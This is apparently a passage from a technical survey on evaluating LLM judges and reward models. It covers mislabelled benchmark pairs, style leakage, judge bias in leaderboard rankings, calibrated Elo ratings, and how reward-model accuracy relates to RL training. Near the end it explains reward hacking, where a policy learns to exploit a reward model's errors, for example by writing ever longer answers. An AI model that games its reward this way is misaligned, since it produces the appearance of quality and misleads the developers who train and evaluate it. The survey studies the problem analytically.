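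The builders also wanted questions that judges were unlikely to have seen in training, so about 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In one domain, the builders added an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u" and used a program to find one answer that follows it and three that don't. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

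The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the published results, 84.1%, but it scored only 66.3% on the precise instructions. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5%. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may well have closed much of the gap.

Many real tasks involve a conversation instead of a single answer. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, with one flaw planted in one turn of the worse conversation. The seven kinds of flaw include inventing an answer, contradicting an earlier turn and forgetting an instruction. To get credit, a judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

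In one pair, the user wrongly believes that a research paper's main contribution was an algorithm called DP-Adam. Both assistants make the same three corrections. The good answer opens with the one the user needs most, that the paper never claimed DP-Adam as new, while the flawed answer opens with the settings of a side experiment. Both answers are accurate, so a judge can't find this flaw by checking facts.

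Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges and the conversation pairs on one scale, treating each verdict as a match between judge and pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at 1959 and gpt-oss-20b last at 762. The hardest kind of pair, in which the assistant fails to ask for a needed clarification, had a median rating of 1525. For a pair at that median, the ratings imply a 92% chance of full credit for Gemini and about 1% for gpt-oss-20b. The benchmark therefore separates weak judges from strong ones very well, but leaves the strongest judges less room to improve their scores.

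GPT-5.5's second place is less reliable because it was judging conversations it wrote. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to 7th place and Opus rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, and Gemini was first on both sets.

### Why filtering by failure collects wrong labels

A quick way to get hard pairs is to run a good judge on a large set and keep the pairs it gets wrong. But a judge also appears to be wrong when it picks the better answer and the label is mistaken. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and a judge picks the truly better answer 90% of the time:

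| | Pairs | Judge disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The filter keeps 140 pairs, and 45 of them (32%) have the wrong label, up from 5% in the full set. This share rises with a more accurate judge. If the judge is right 98% of the time, the filter keeps 19 correctly labelled pairs and 49 mislabelled ones, so 72% of the new "hard" set is mislabelled, and the judge that most often prefers the worse answer would score highest on it.

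Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with image classifiers instead of judges, using test images from ImageNet. People have relabelled this photo collection twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The figures may differ for pairs of answers, but the cause is the same.

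Careful checking by people can prevent much of this. For ImageNet-A, people selected the clear photos from those that a classifier got wrong. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet without the manual step, 24% of the resulting labels were wrong. LLMBar may be another example, since its pairs were also filtered by model failure but people checked them by hand. Land and Bikel flagged only 4% to 7% of the pairs in each of its parts as suspicious, compared with 18% of one group of MT-Bench pairs whose labels came from GPT-4's scores.

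Tang and colleagues looked for the same problem in RankJudge. They had already dropped every pair on which all the judges were right or all were wrong, which left 703 pairs. They checked a random sample of 120 by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest pairs. "Ambiguous" means that the flaw fits more than one of the seven kinds, so the label for which conversation is better may still be right.

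They removed those 17 pairs and the hardest 5% of the rest, another 34 pairs. Some flawed pairs probably remain. If the sample is typical, about 83 of the 583 unchecked pairs also have a problem. Even if all 34 of the hardest pairs were among those 83, about 49 would remain in the published set of 652, or 7%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be several percentage points higher or lower. Removing the hardest pairs barely changes the ranking of the judges, though, so these errors matter more for a judge's absolute score than for its rank.

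As further evidence, the researchers trained a small model on pairs of different difficulty. With the same number of pairs, training on the hardest fifth gave less than half the accuracy of training on the easiest three fifths. The researchers attribute this to wrong labels, but a small model may also learn little from correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for it.

### Finding wrong labels with 114 models

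Nobody can recheck 20,000 items by hand, so Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels in the models' own answers. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of them for judges, and used a form of item response theory:

$$P(\text{model matches the label}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. $c$ is the chance that an extremely weak model matches the label, and $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model does. On a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. If weak models match the label half the time and strong ones only 10% of the time, a $d$ near 0 fits better. The researchers fitted each item once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged it if the second fit was better.

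Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyse. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for each answer. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. GPT-5.4 may share the errors of the models that produced the flags, so Land and Bikel also reviewed the strongest flags themselves.

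Some of Land and Bikel's own decisions are open to dispute. One item asks for a program that rounds an average to the nearest whole number. The two programs differ only when the average ends in .5, where the one labelled better rounds down and the other rounds up. Land and Bikel call the label wrong, but 2.5 is equally near to 2 and 3, so rounding either way fits the question as they summarize it.

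The table shows the flagged share for the four judge benchmarks, calculated from the published counts:

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Part with the most flags |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4% | Ordinary chat, 13% |
| RM-Bench | 7% | Hard chat, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 9% | Knowledge, 14% |
| RewardBench 2 (five of six domains) | 10% | Precise instructions, 21% |

Nearly a third of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs are therefore suspect. Every general-purpose model also disagreed with the label on another 27 items across the benchmarks, 15 of which were hard chat pairs from RM-Bench. In most of these, the response labelled as better is a one-sentence summary and the other is a full answer, as in the escargot pair. A low score on the hard chat pairs could mean that a judge is easily swayed by style, or that it prefers full, usable answers to short summaries.

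Other errors come from older datasets. One JudgeBench problem is to find how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curve. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but the source dataset's answer key gives 198.7, so JudgeBench treats 198.7 as correct and pairs it with 202.7, which is also wrong. Errors like this help explain why the best judges, which score about 95%, may have little room to improve on JudgeBench.

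The method can't distinguish a mislabelled question from a correctly labelled one that misleads strong models. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which two independent experts had both chosen the labelled answer. Those six labels may be right, and the models may have chosen a plausible wrong option. Questions that mislead strong models in this way are the most valuable ones for testing frontier judges, and only someone with the right knowledge can confirm that their labels are right. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as items to review, not as corrections.

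The flags also cast doubt on the top score on RewardBench 2, held by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On suspect items in the judge benchmarks, the model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its 40 million training pairs may have included some of the benchmark items, or its developers may have chosen training data that raised benchmark scores. Land and Bikel couldn't check because the training data isn't public. If the 40-point difference held for every flagged item in RewardBench 2, it would add about four points to the model's score, twice its lead over second place.

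### How much a rule can score without reading the content

Even with correct labels, a pair is a poor test if the judge can find the better answer from its length or layout. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures this with simple programs that see only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. The researchers trained the programs on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. Guessing would score 50%:

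| Benchmark | Pairs on which the program matched the label |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

According to the abstract, such programs reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The range covers only these four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers rather than pairs.

RewardBench was designed to remove the advantage of length, so that the better answer would not usually be the longer one. The correction went too far, and picking the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs. A judge with the more familiar preference for long answers would score about 40% if it went by length alone.

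The researchers conclude that high agreement with such labels is not evidence of valid judging. That conclusion is too strong for a judge that scores 95%, since surface features account for only 62%. The programs had also learned from each benchmark's own labels, which a prompted judge normally hasn't. A program trained on one set and tested on another did only slightly better than chance, though the researchers could try this on just two combinations of sets because the others use different kinds of labels. Label leakage through surface features is more worrying for reward models, whose training data may contain the same patterns as a benchmark, and for comparisons between judges with similar scores.

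On MT-Bench, the high figure may partly reflect voters' real taste for longer answers.

RM-Bench's labels are the hardest to guess from style because its builders varied style on purpose. But the same design produced the one-sentence answers that account for many of its suspect labels. A builder could still vary style and avoid much of this problem by requiring even the shortest version to answer the question.

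### Whether a judge notices a small change

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses scientific claims in its validity test, which requires a judge to change its verdict only when the relevant quality changes. The judge has to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. If the evidence supports "The method may improve performance in this basin", one kind of edit widens the scope, for example to "all basins", and another strengthens the claim, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits change only the wording or layout.

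Three people labelled each edited pair without knowing what the edit was meant to do, and the researchers kept only the pairs where a majority agreed with the intended effect. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless passed. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. People also disagreed about whether a more precise description changes what a sentence claims.

The researchers had each judge give a score, then set the cut-off between verdicts so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. With that cut-off, the seven judges changed their verdicts on 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened it. Deleting a cautious word such as "may" had the least effect, changing 21% of verdicts. Overall, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often (56%) and Llama 4 Scout least often (9%).

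The paper presents sensitivity as the neglected half of validity, although benchmarks with planted errors had already tested it. Those benchmarks rarely include harmless edits to the same material, and without them a judge that changes its verdict at random can appear sensitive to errors. The results cover one narrow quality and seven judges, most of them small or inexpensive, so they don't show that a frontier model would miss as many changes.

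### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A planted error can differ from a natural one in ways that affect the result. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation usually builds the rest of its answer on it, while a model told to insert an error may leave the surrounding text correct. That contradiction could make the planted error easier to find. However, RankJudge instructs its generator to keep the tone and length of the flawed turn the same as in the other turns, which could make the error harder to find.

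A judge's accuracy also depends on which flaws the test pairs contain. Tang and colleagues chose each pair's type of flaw at random, with equal probability, then discarded pairs that failed their automatic checks. Pairs with a badly organized answer, like the one about DP-Adam, often failed because the flaw was too mild, and only 30 of 174 reached the published set. Of the 171 pairs with a needless refusal, 140 did. Needless refusals were also among the easiest flaws to find, with a median rating of 849. On a pair with that rating, a judge rated 1307, such as DeepSeek V3.2, has a 93% chance of full credit. On a typical pair where the flaw is a missing request for clarification, its chance is 22%. Its accuracy in a real product would therefore depend heavily on which flaws are common there, and a test that samples flaws equally can't show which those are.

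The order of the 19 judges stayed stable when a different model wrote the conversations, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the writer. But both sets of conversations used the same seven flaws and the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would hold for errors nobody planted.

RewardBench 2 allows an easy first test. In its factuality domain, some bad answers contain errors that models made on their own, and others come from models told to make subtle mistakes. A researcher could score the same judges on each group separately. If the judges' ranking differed between the two groups, or if some judges caught planted errors much more easily, planted errors would be a poor substitute for natural ones.

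A stronger test would start with a random sample of answers from a working product, because answers that users complain about would mostly contain errors that people notice easily. Experts would look for errors in the sample without seeing any judge's verdict, and record the kind and seriousness of each one. Researchers could then plant errors of the same kinds, in the same proportions, in sound answers from that product and run the judges on both sets of answers.

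## Whether accurate verdicts give accurate rankings of systems

A leaderboard averages thousands of verdicts. This cancels errors that fall equally on both systems, but not errors that favour one of them.

### What averaging can repair

Suppose system A gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and a judge is right 65% of the time whichever system is better. The judge picks A on 65% of the questions that A truly wins and, by mistake, on 35% of those that B wins:

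$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

System A still comes out ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 3, and a smaller lead takes more questions to distinguish from chance. A lead of $d$ reaches the usual 5% significance level at about $n = (0.98/d)^2$ questions, which is 96 with a perfect judge and about 1,070 with this one. AI verdicts are cheap, so a developer can often afford the extra ones.

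Now suppose that a second judge leans towards B, perhaps because B writes longer answers:

| | Judge with even errors | Judge that leans towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when A is better | 65% | 61% |
| Right when B is better | 65% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 64.2% |
| A's measured win rate | 53% | 49% |

The lean lowers A's win rate by four points and puts the wrong system first. Adding questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain, and with 20,000 questions B's lead would probably be statistically significant. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because the two judges' accuracy differs by less than one percentage point.

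According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study, a judge behaving the same way towards every system is enough to recover their ranking when scores have two levels, such as right and wrong, but not when they have three or more. For example, if every answer from system X deserves 1 out of 2, while 55% of system Y's answers deserve 2 and the rest deserve 0, Y has the higher true average, at 1.1 to X's 1. But if the judge gives 1 to half of the answers that deserve 2, whichever system wrote them, and scores all other answers correctly, Y's measured average falls to 0.825 and X ranks first.

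### Bradley–Terry ratings and Kendall's tau

Leaderboards with many systems usually convert wins into Bradley–Terry ratings. The formula is the same as in reward models, but it gives each system a strength instead of giving each answer a score. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the observed wins and losses, so two systems can get comparable ratings even if they were never compared directly. Most leaderboards then multiply the strengths by about 174 and add a constant, which puts them on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

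To compare a judge's ranking with a human one, researchers often use Kendall's tau. If no systems are tied, it is

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs. If the judge gets 34 of them in the human order, tau is 32/36, or 0.89. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs are in the wrong order.

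### JuStRank

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges rank systems. The judges scored answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Ten judges were language models, each asked for verdicts in four ways, and eight were reward models, making 48 setups in total. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which included 59 of the systems.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, so it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as humans did. Small judges did nearly as well. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4o at 0.82, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.78, although it scored only 41% on JudgeBench. These figures slightly overstate how well the judges rank systems, because each is the best result from several setups.

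The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered nearly as much as their choice of model. Language models did best when they scored each answer, either with a number (average tau 0.75) or in words from "very bad" to "very good" (0.74). They averaged 0.71 when they compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

The study also shows which errors damage a ranking. Many judges exaggerated real differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration is an error, but it makes the better system easier to identify, and judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings. Judges whose errors favoured particular systems tended to produce worse rankings. For example, many judges ranked the chat model Athene-70B first, and their median rank for GPT-4-0613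 was 38th, although people had ranked it 27th.

Gera and colleagues found that judges with higher scores on RewardBench didn't always produce better rankings of systems. A weakness of the study is that the Chatbot Arena votes came from different prompts than the study used. The researchers assume the two sets are similar enough because the builders of the study's set designed it to match Chatbot Arena's prompts.

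### AutoEval

In July 2026 Arena described AutoEval, which rates a new model before many people have voted on it. AutoEval takes real prompts and existing answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. A reward model that Arena trained on its users' votes then compares each new answer with the existing one. Each comparison produces a probability instead of a win or loss, and Arena combines these probabilities with people's votes on the other models to calculate the new model's rating.

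Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested AutoEval on models released later. AutoEval's rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with live human votes. Across more than 40 test models, it picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. These gaps are small, but the 90% figure, as worded, also includes pairs with much larger gaps, so accuracy between 10 and 15 points could be well below 90%.

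Arena ran this test itself and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells evaluation services to AI developers. The result is still plausible. The reward model learned from the same population of voters whose choices it predicts, so it should reflect most of their tastes. A general-purpose judge has had no such training, so Arena's figures are weak evidence of how well one would do.

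### Why a wide spread of systems inflates the correlation

A judge can have a high rank correlation and still be unable to separate similar systems. Suppose 40 systems fall into eight groups of five, where systems in the same group are almost equal and the groups are far apart. A judge always puts the groups in the right order but guesses within them. Of the 780 pairs, 700 are between groups, and the judge gets all of them right. It gets about 40 of the 80 pairs within groups right by luck. Its tau is (740 − 40)/780, or 0.90, but it is no better than chance at choosing among the five best systems.

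Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) argue in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that researchers often validate a judge on dozens of search systems of very different quality, then use it to compare a few strong ones or small variations of a single system. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, judges had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences and favoured search systems built on language models.

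### Systems that are close in quality

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured the effect on popular automatic leaderboards. They compared each leaderboard's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with similar scores on the automatic leaderboard. These are the values of tau for three of them:

| Leaderboard | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
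|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Recent papers report improvements of roughly two points on these leaderboards. For systems that close in score, a tau of 0.20 means that people agree with the leaderboard's order for only about 60% of pairs. A two-point gain on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

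This doesn't prove that the judges are biased. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance alone can easily move the difference between two models by two points, though more prompts would reduce this variation. The human ratings of similar models are also uncertain, which would lower tau even for a perfect judge. Xu and colleagues also chose the close pairs by automatic scores rather than human scores. That matches the situation of someone reading a reported gain, but it selects pairs on which the judge had already found little difference.

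Part of the problem is that every model is compared with the same reference model. If the reference is far stronger than two test models, it beats both on nearly every prompt, and their scores hardly differ. On WildBench, another leaderboard, tau for pairs of models within two points of each other was zero or negative with each of three reference models, but 0.46 when the researchers averaged across all three. But averaging also tripled the number of verdicts, and when they mixed references on AlpacaEval without adding verdicts, the results didn't consistently improve.

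### A change of judge

A second way to test a ranking is to repeat it with another judge. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, changing the judge often reordered the models, and the judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.35 with those of human panels.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which covered 33 pairs of systems drawn from nine, and each comparison had one human vote. Five judges saw every comparison with the two answers in both orders. Han and Kim expected low agreement on single verdicts but a median rank correlation (tau) above 0.8. Agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

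The last column covers the 23 pairs on which the human votes significantly favoured one system. It shows how many of each judge's own significant results agreed with people's:

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Significant results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
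| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The kappas are lower than they would be on most sets because the researchers removed comparisons that people called a tie, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Even so, the difference between 0.27 and 0.89 for Haiku shows how much averaging can offset errors in individual verdicts.

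In comparisons between an Anthropic system and another company's, Luna scored the Anthropic system about 25 percentage points higher than voters did. People had ranked the three Anthropic systems last, so Luna's higher scores disrupted the order. Haiku and Flash-Lite scored the Anthropic systems 10 to 11 points lower than voters did, which only pushed the bottom three further down. These two judges may have been exaggerating real differences, or they may have had a bias that happened to match the voters' ranking. With other systems in the test, the same bias could have lowered their high tau.

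Han and Kim also calculated how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the human result reliably. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs needed 50 or more, because individual voters are noisier. Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reliably reproduce the human result on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair).

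All five judges ranked the same nine systems, a much narrower set than JuStRank's. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may not apply to the model in normal use.

### Confirming one judge with another

Developers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant results matched the human ones. When two judges agreed on a significant result, the figure rose to 90%.

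The whole gain from requiring two judges to agree came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so confirmation added nothing. When Luna was one of the two judges, 7 of 8 confirmed results were right, but the other 15 pairs produced no confirmed result. Luna alone was right on 7 of 14, no better than chance. Requiring a good judge's results to be confirmed by one that chooses at random discards half of them and leaves the share of correct ones unchanged.

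Han and Kim point out that a developer who sees only one result can't tell agreement with Luna from agreement with Flash-Lite. Over many comparisons the difference would show, because Luna rarely confirmed anything. A third judge's verdicts could then suggest which of the first two was at fault, although two judges with the same bias would outvote a better one. A majority vote of all five judges reached a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges reached alone.

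All three judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where none called a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. As in Arena's comparison of twelve judges, each item had only one vote, so there is no way to tell whether the voters or the judges were wrong. But all three judges got the wrong result on only one of the 23 pairs, which suggests that much of this disagreement was noise in single votes.

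After seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, the researchers departed from their registered plan in two main ways. They dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, for what they describe as logistical reasons, and they changed the rule for majority votes. The change to the voting rule doesn't affect any of the hypotheses, but a sixth judge could have changed the median tau and the test of confirmation. The study is also small, so one wrong result among 23 pairs makes a difference of four percentage points, and the benefit of confirmation depends entirely on one bad judge.

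### Right order, wrong distances

A judge can rank systems correctly and still badly misstate the gaps between them. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight judges rate 55 models, with about 25,000 comparisons per judge. The judges' verdicts agreed only weakly with human votes (kappa between 0.15 and 0.23), but their rankings correlated strongly with the human ranking (Spearman between 0.87 and 0.98). Their ratings were still wrong by an average of 46 Elo points, mostly because they rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

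The researchers trace this to counting every preference as a full win. Suppose a judge slightly prefers system X's answer on 80 of 100 questions and system Y's on the other 20, and people agree with each of these preferences only 60% of the time. If each preference counts as a full win, X has a win rate of 80% and a lead of 241 Elo points. But people would prefer X on only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of questions, a lead of 42 points.

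Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win or loss with a calibrated probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

Here $s$ is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and $\beta$ is a number fitted to human votes on other models. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a one-point difference counts as a 62% chance of a win and a four-point difference as 88%. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, without using any human votes on the model being rated.

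Calibration hardly changed the order of the models. It corrects how far apart the systems appear but doesn't remove a bias towards a particular one. It also gives more accurate margins of error. Depending on the judge, the typical 90% interval for a new model's rating narrowed from 132–261 points to 74–143 points. Even a 74-point interval is too wide to separate models that differ by 10 or 20 points.

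The method depends on score differences that help predict whether people will agree with the judge. On a set of French comparisons, two Qwen judges' score differences were poor predictors of human agreement, and calibration lowered their rank correlations from 0.85 and 0.81 to 0.66 and 0.58. One of the two changed its preferred answer on 47% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which was a clear warning sign. Margins of error also go out of date. When the researchers reused the old interval calibration on newer Arena votes, the 90% intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time.

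### When weak verdicts do no harm

Inaccurate individual verdicts do not harm a ranking if the judge's errors affect the systems about equally, the test has enough items to make up for the weaker signal, and the true gap between the systems is larger than any remaining bias toward one of them. The first condition is more likely to hold for two versions of the same model, because they often share a style. But a change in training that makes answers longer or more polished can create uneven errors, which averaging does not remove. A developer who acts on each verdict separately, such as one who uses a judge to block harmful replies, still needs the individual verdicts to be accurate.

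To test a particular comparison, a developer can have people label a random sample of its items, then calculate the judge's accuracy separately for the items each system won. In the example at the start of this section, accuracies of 65% and 65% would be harmless, but 61% and 69% would reverse the result. Telling these two cases apart takes more than 500 labelled items, whereas about 100 human verdicts would show a significant difference between the systems without the judge. For a single comparison with a judge this weak, the developer is therefore better off using the human verdicts alone. The test is worth doing when the same judge will compare many similar systems, provided that its lean stays the same across those comparisons.

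A cheaper check uses pairs of systems that people have already compared. The developer finds pairs where the judge measured a gap about as large as the present one, and counts how often people agreed with the judge's order. If they agreed on only 60% of these pairs, as they did for two-point gaps on AlpacaEval, the judge's new ranking is little better than a guess. If they agreed on 95%, the developer can probably rely on it. The systems in the earlier pairs should differ from each other in the same way as the two new ones. For example, a judge's record on models from different companies is weak evidence of whether it can compare a model with a version trained to write longer answers.

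## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness for training and oversight

A reward model used in training changes the policy, so its errors affect which answers it has to score next, whereas a judge that ranks finished systems doesn't change them. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted training results fairly well, but they used DPO, in which the policy writes no new answers during training. Their experiment was therefore an easier test for reward models than reinforcement learning would be.

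### How a reward model steers training

Most developers use a policy-gradient method, such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO. These differ in detail but share a cycle:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to a training prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The training program makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.
4. The changed policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

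The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$.

A benchmark usually measures how often a reward model correctly ranks the answers in a fixed set of pairs. Those answers mostly come from models other than the policy being trained, so a reward model may be accurate on them and poor on what the policy writes. Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly each training step changes the policy. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer, it gets only a few benchmark pairs wrong, but the policy can learn to write that kind of answer all the time, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

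*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a typical case in which a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer and longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a style-adjusted chat benchmark.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the link between accuracy and training results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Nobody can calculate the true quality of every answer a policy writes, so they used one reward model as the truth. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then paired each model, as the truth, with each of the other nine, as an imperfect copy, which gave 90 combinations.

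For each combination, the researchers measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench. They then used the copy for best-of-N selection and for PPO training, and calculated how much of the possible gain it achieved:

$$\frac{Q_{\text{copy}} - Q_{\text{start}}}{Q_{\text{truth}} - Q_{\text{start}}}$$

$Q$ is the average true score of the policy's answers at the start, after optimizing for the copy, or after optimizing for the true score.

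Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. These correlations are stronger than the abstract's description of the relationship as "weak" suggests, but copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Choosing the most accurate copy also did not reliably give the best policy. If a choice scores 1 point for finding the best of the nine policies, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third and so on, the most accurate copy scored an average of 0.52 under PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31.

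The researchers also varied how they measured accuracy. Testing on answers from the same model as the policy raised the correlation with PPO results only slightly, to 0.65, and lowered the correlation with best-of-N results to 0.64. The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more. For PPO, the most useful pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because a policy in training soon writes few bad answers. Testing on pairs from the same subject helped predict best-of-N results but not PPO results. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results in maths.

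Accuracy would be a better guide if a reward model's score were simply the true score plus random noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real depends only on the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

On this assumption, about 10% of the apparent gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and 90% at 90%. Not all the best-of-N results fit this pattern. With one reward model as the truth, true quality hardly ever fell as selection intensified. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the copies, including some of similar accuracy. Some errors are therefore much easier to exploit than others, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

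All ten reward models had the same base model and training questions, and differed only in their flipped labels. Reward models from different developers vary in many more ways, so accuracy could predict their usefulness better or worse than it did here. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which left the policies freer to exploit the reward models' errors.

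### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how even a perfectly accurate reward model can fail. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another 0.90 and 0.10. Both rank A first, so both are 100% accurate.

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The first reward model gives A a push of 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.505) = 0.0025. The second gives it 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.2, 80 times as strong. Training with the first reward model barely changes the policy, even though every verdict is right.

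The researchers measure this spread by the reward variance, which depends on both the reward model and the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x, y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. The variance is 0.000025 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second.

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a set amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. The theorem applies to true quality as well as the reward model's scores.

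A second theorem is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one can succeed by giving one excellent answer a very high score, even if it ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. A third theorem is that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. A reward model that distinguishes only among the answers one policy writes trains that policy well, but is useless for a policy that never writes them.

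These theorems show that the outcomes they describe are possible, but not how often they occur. The second and third also assume a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each complete answer separately, whereas training a language model on one answer also changes the probabilities of its other answers.

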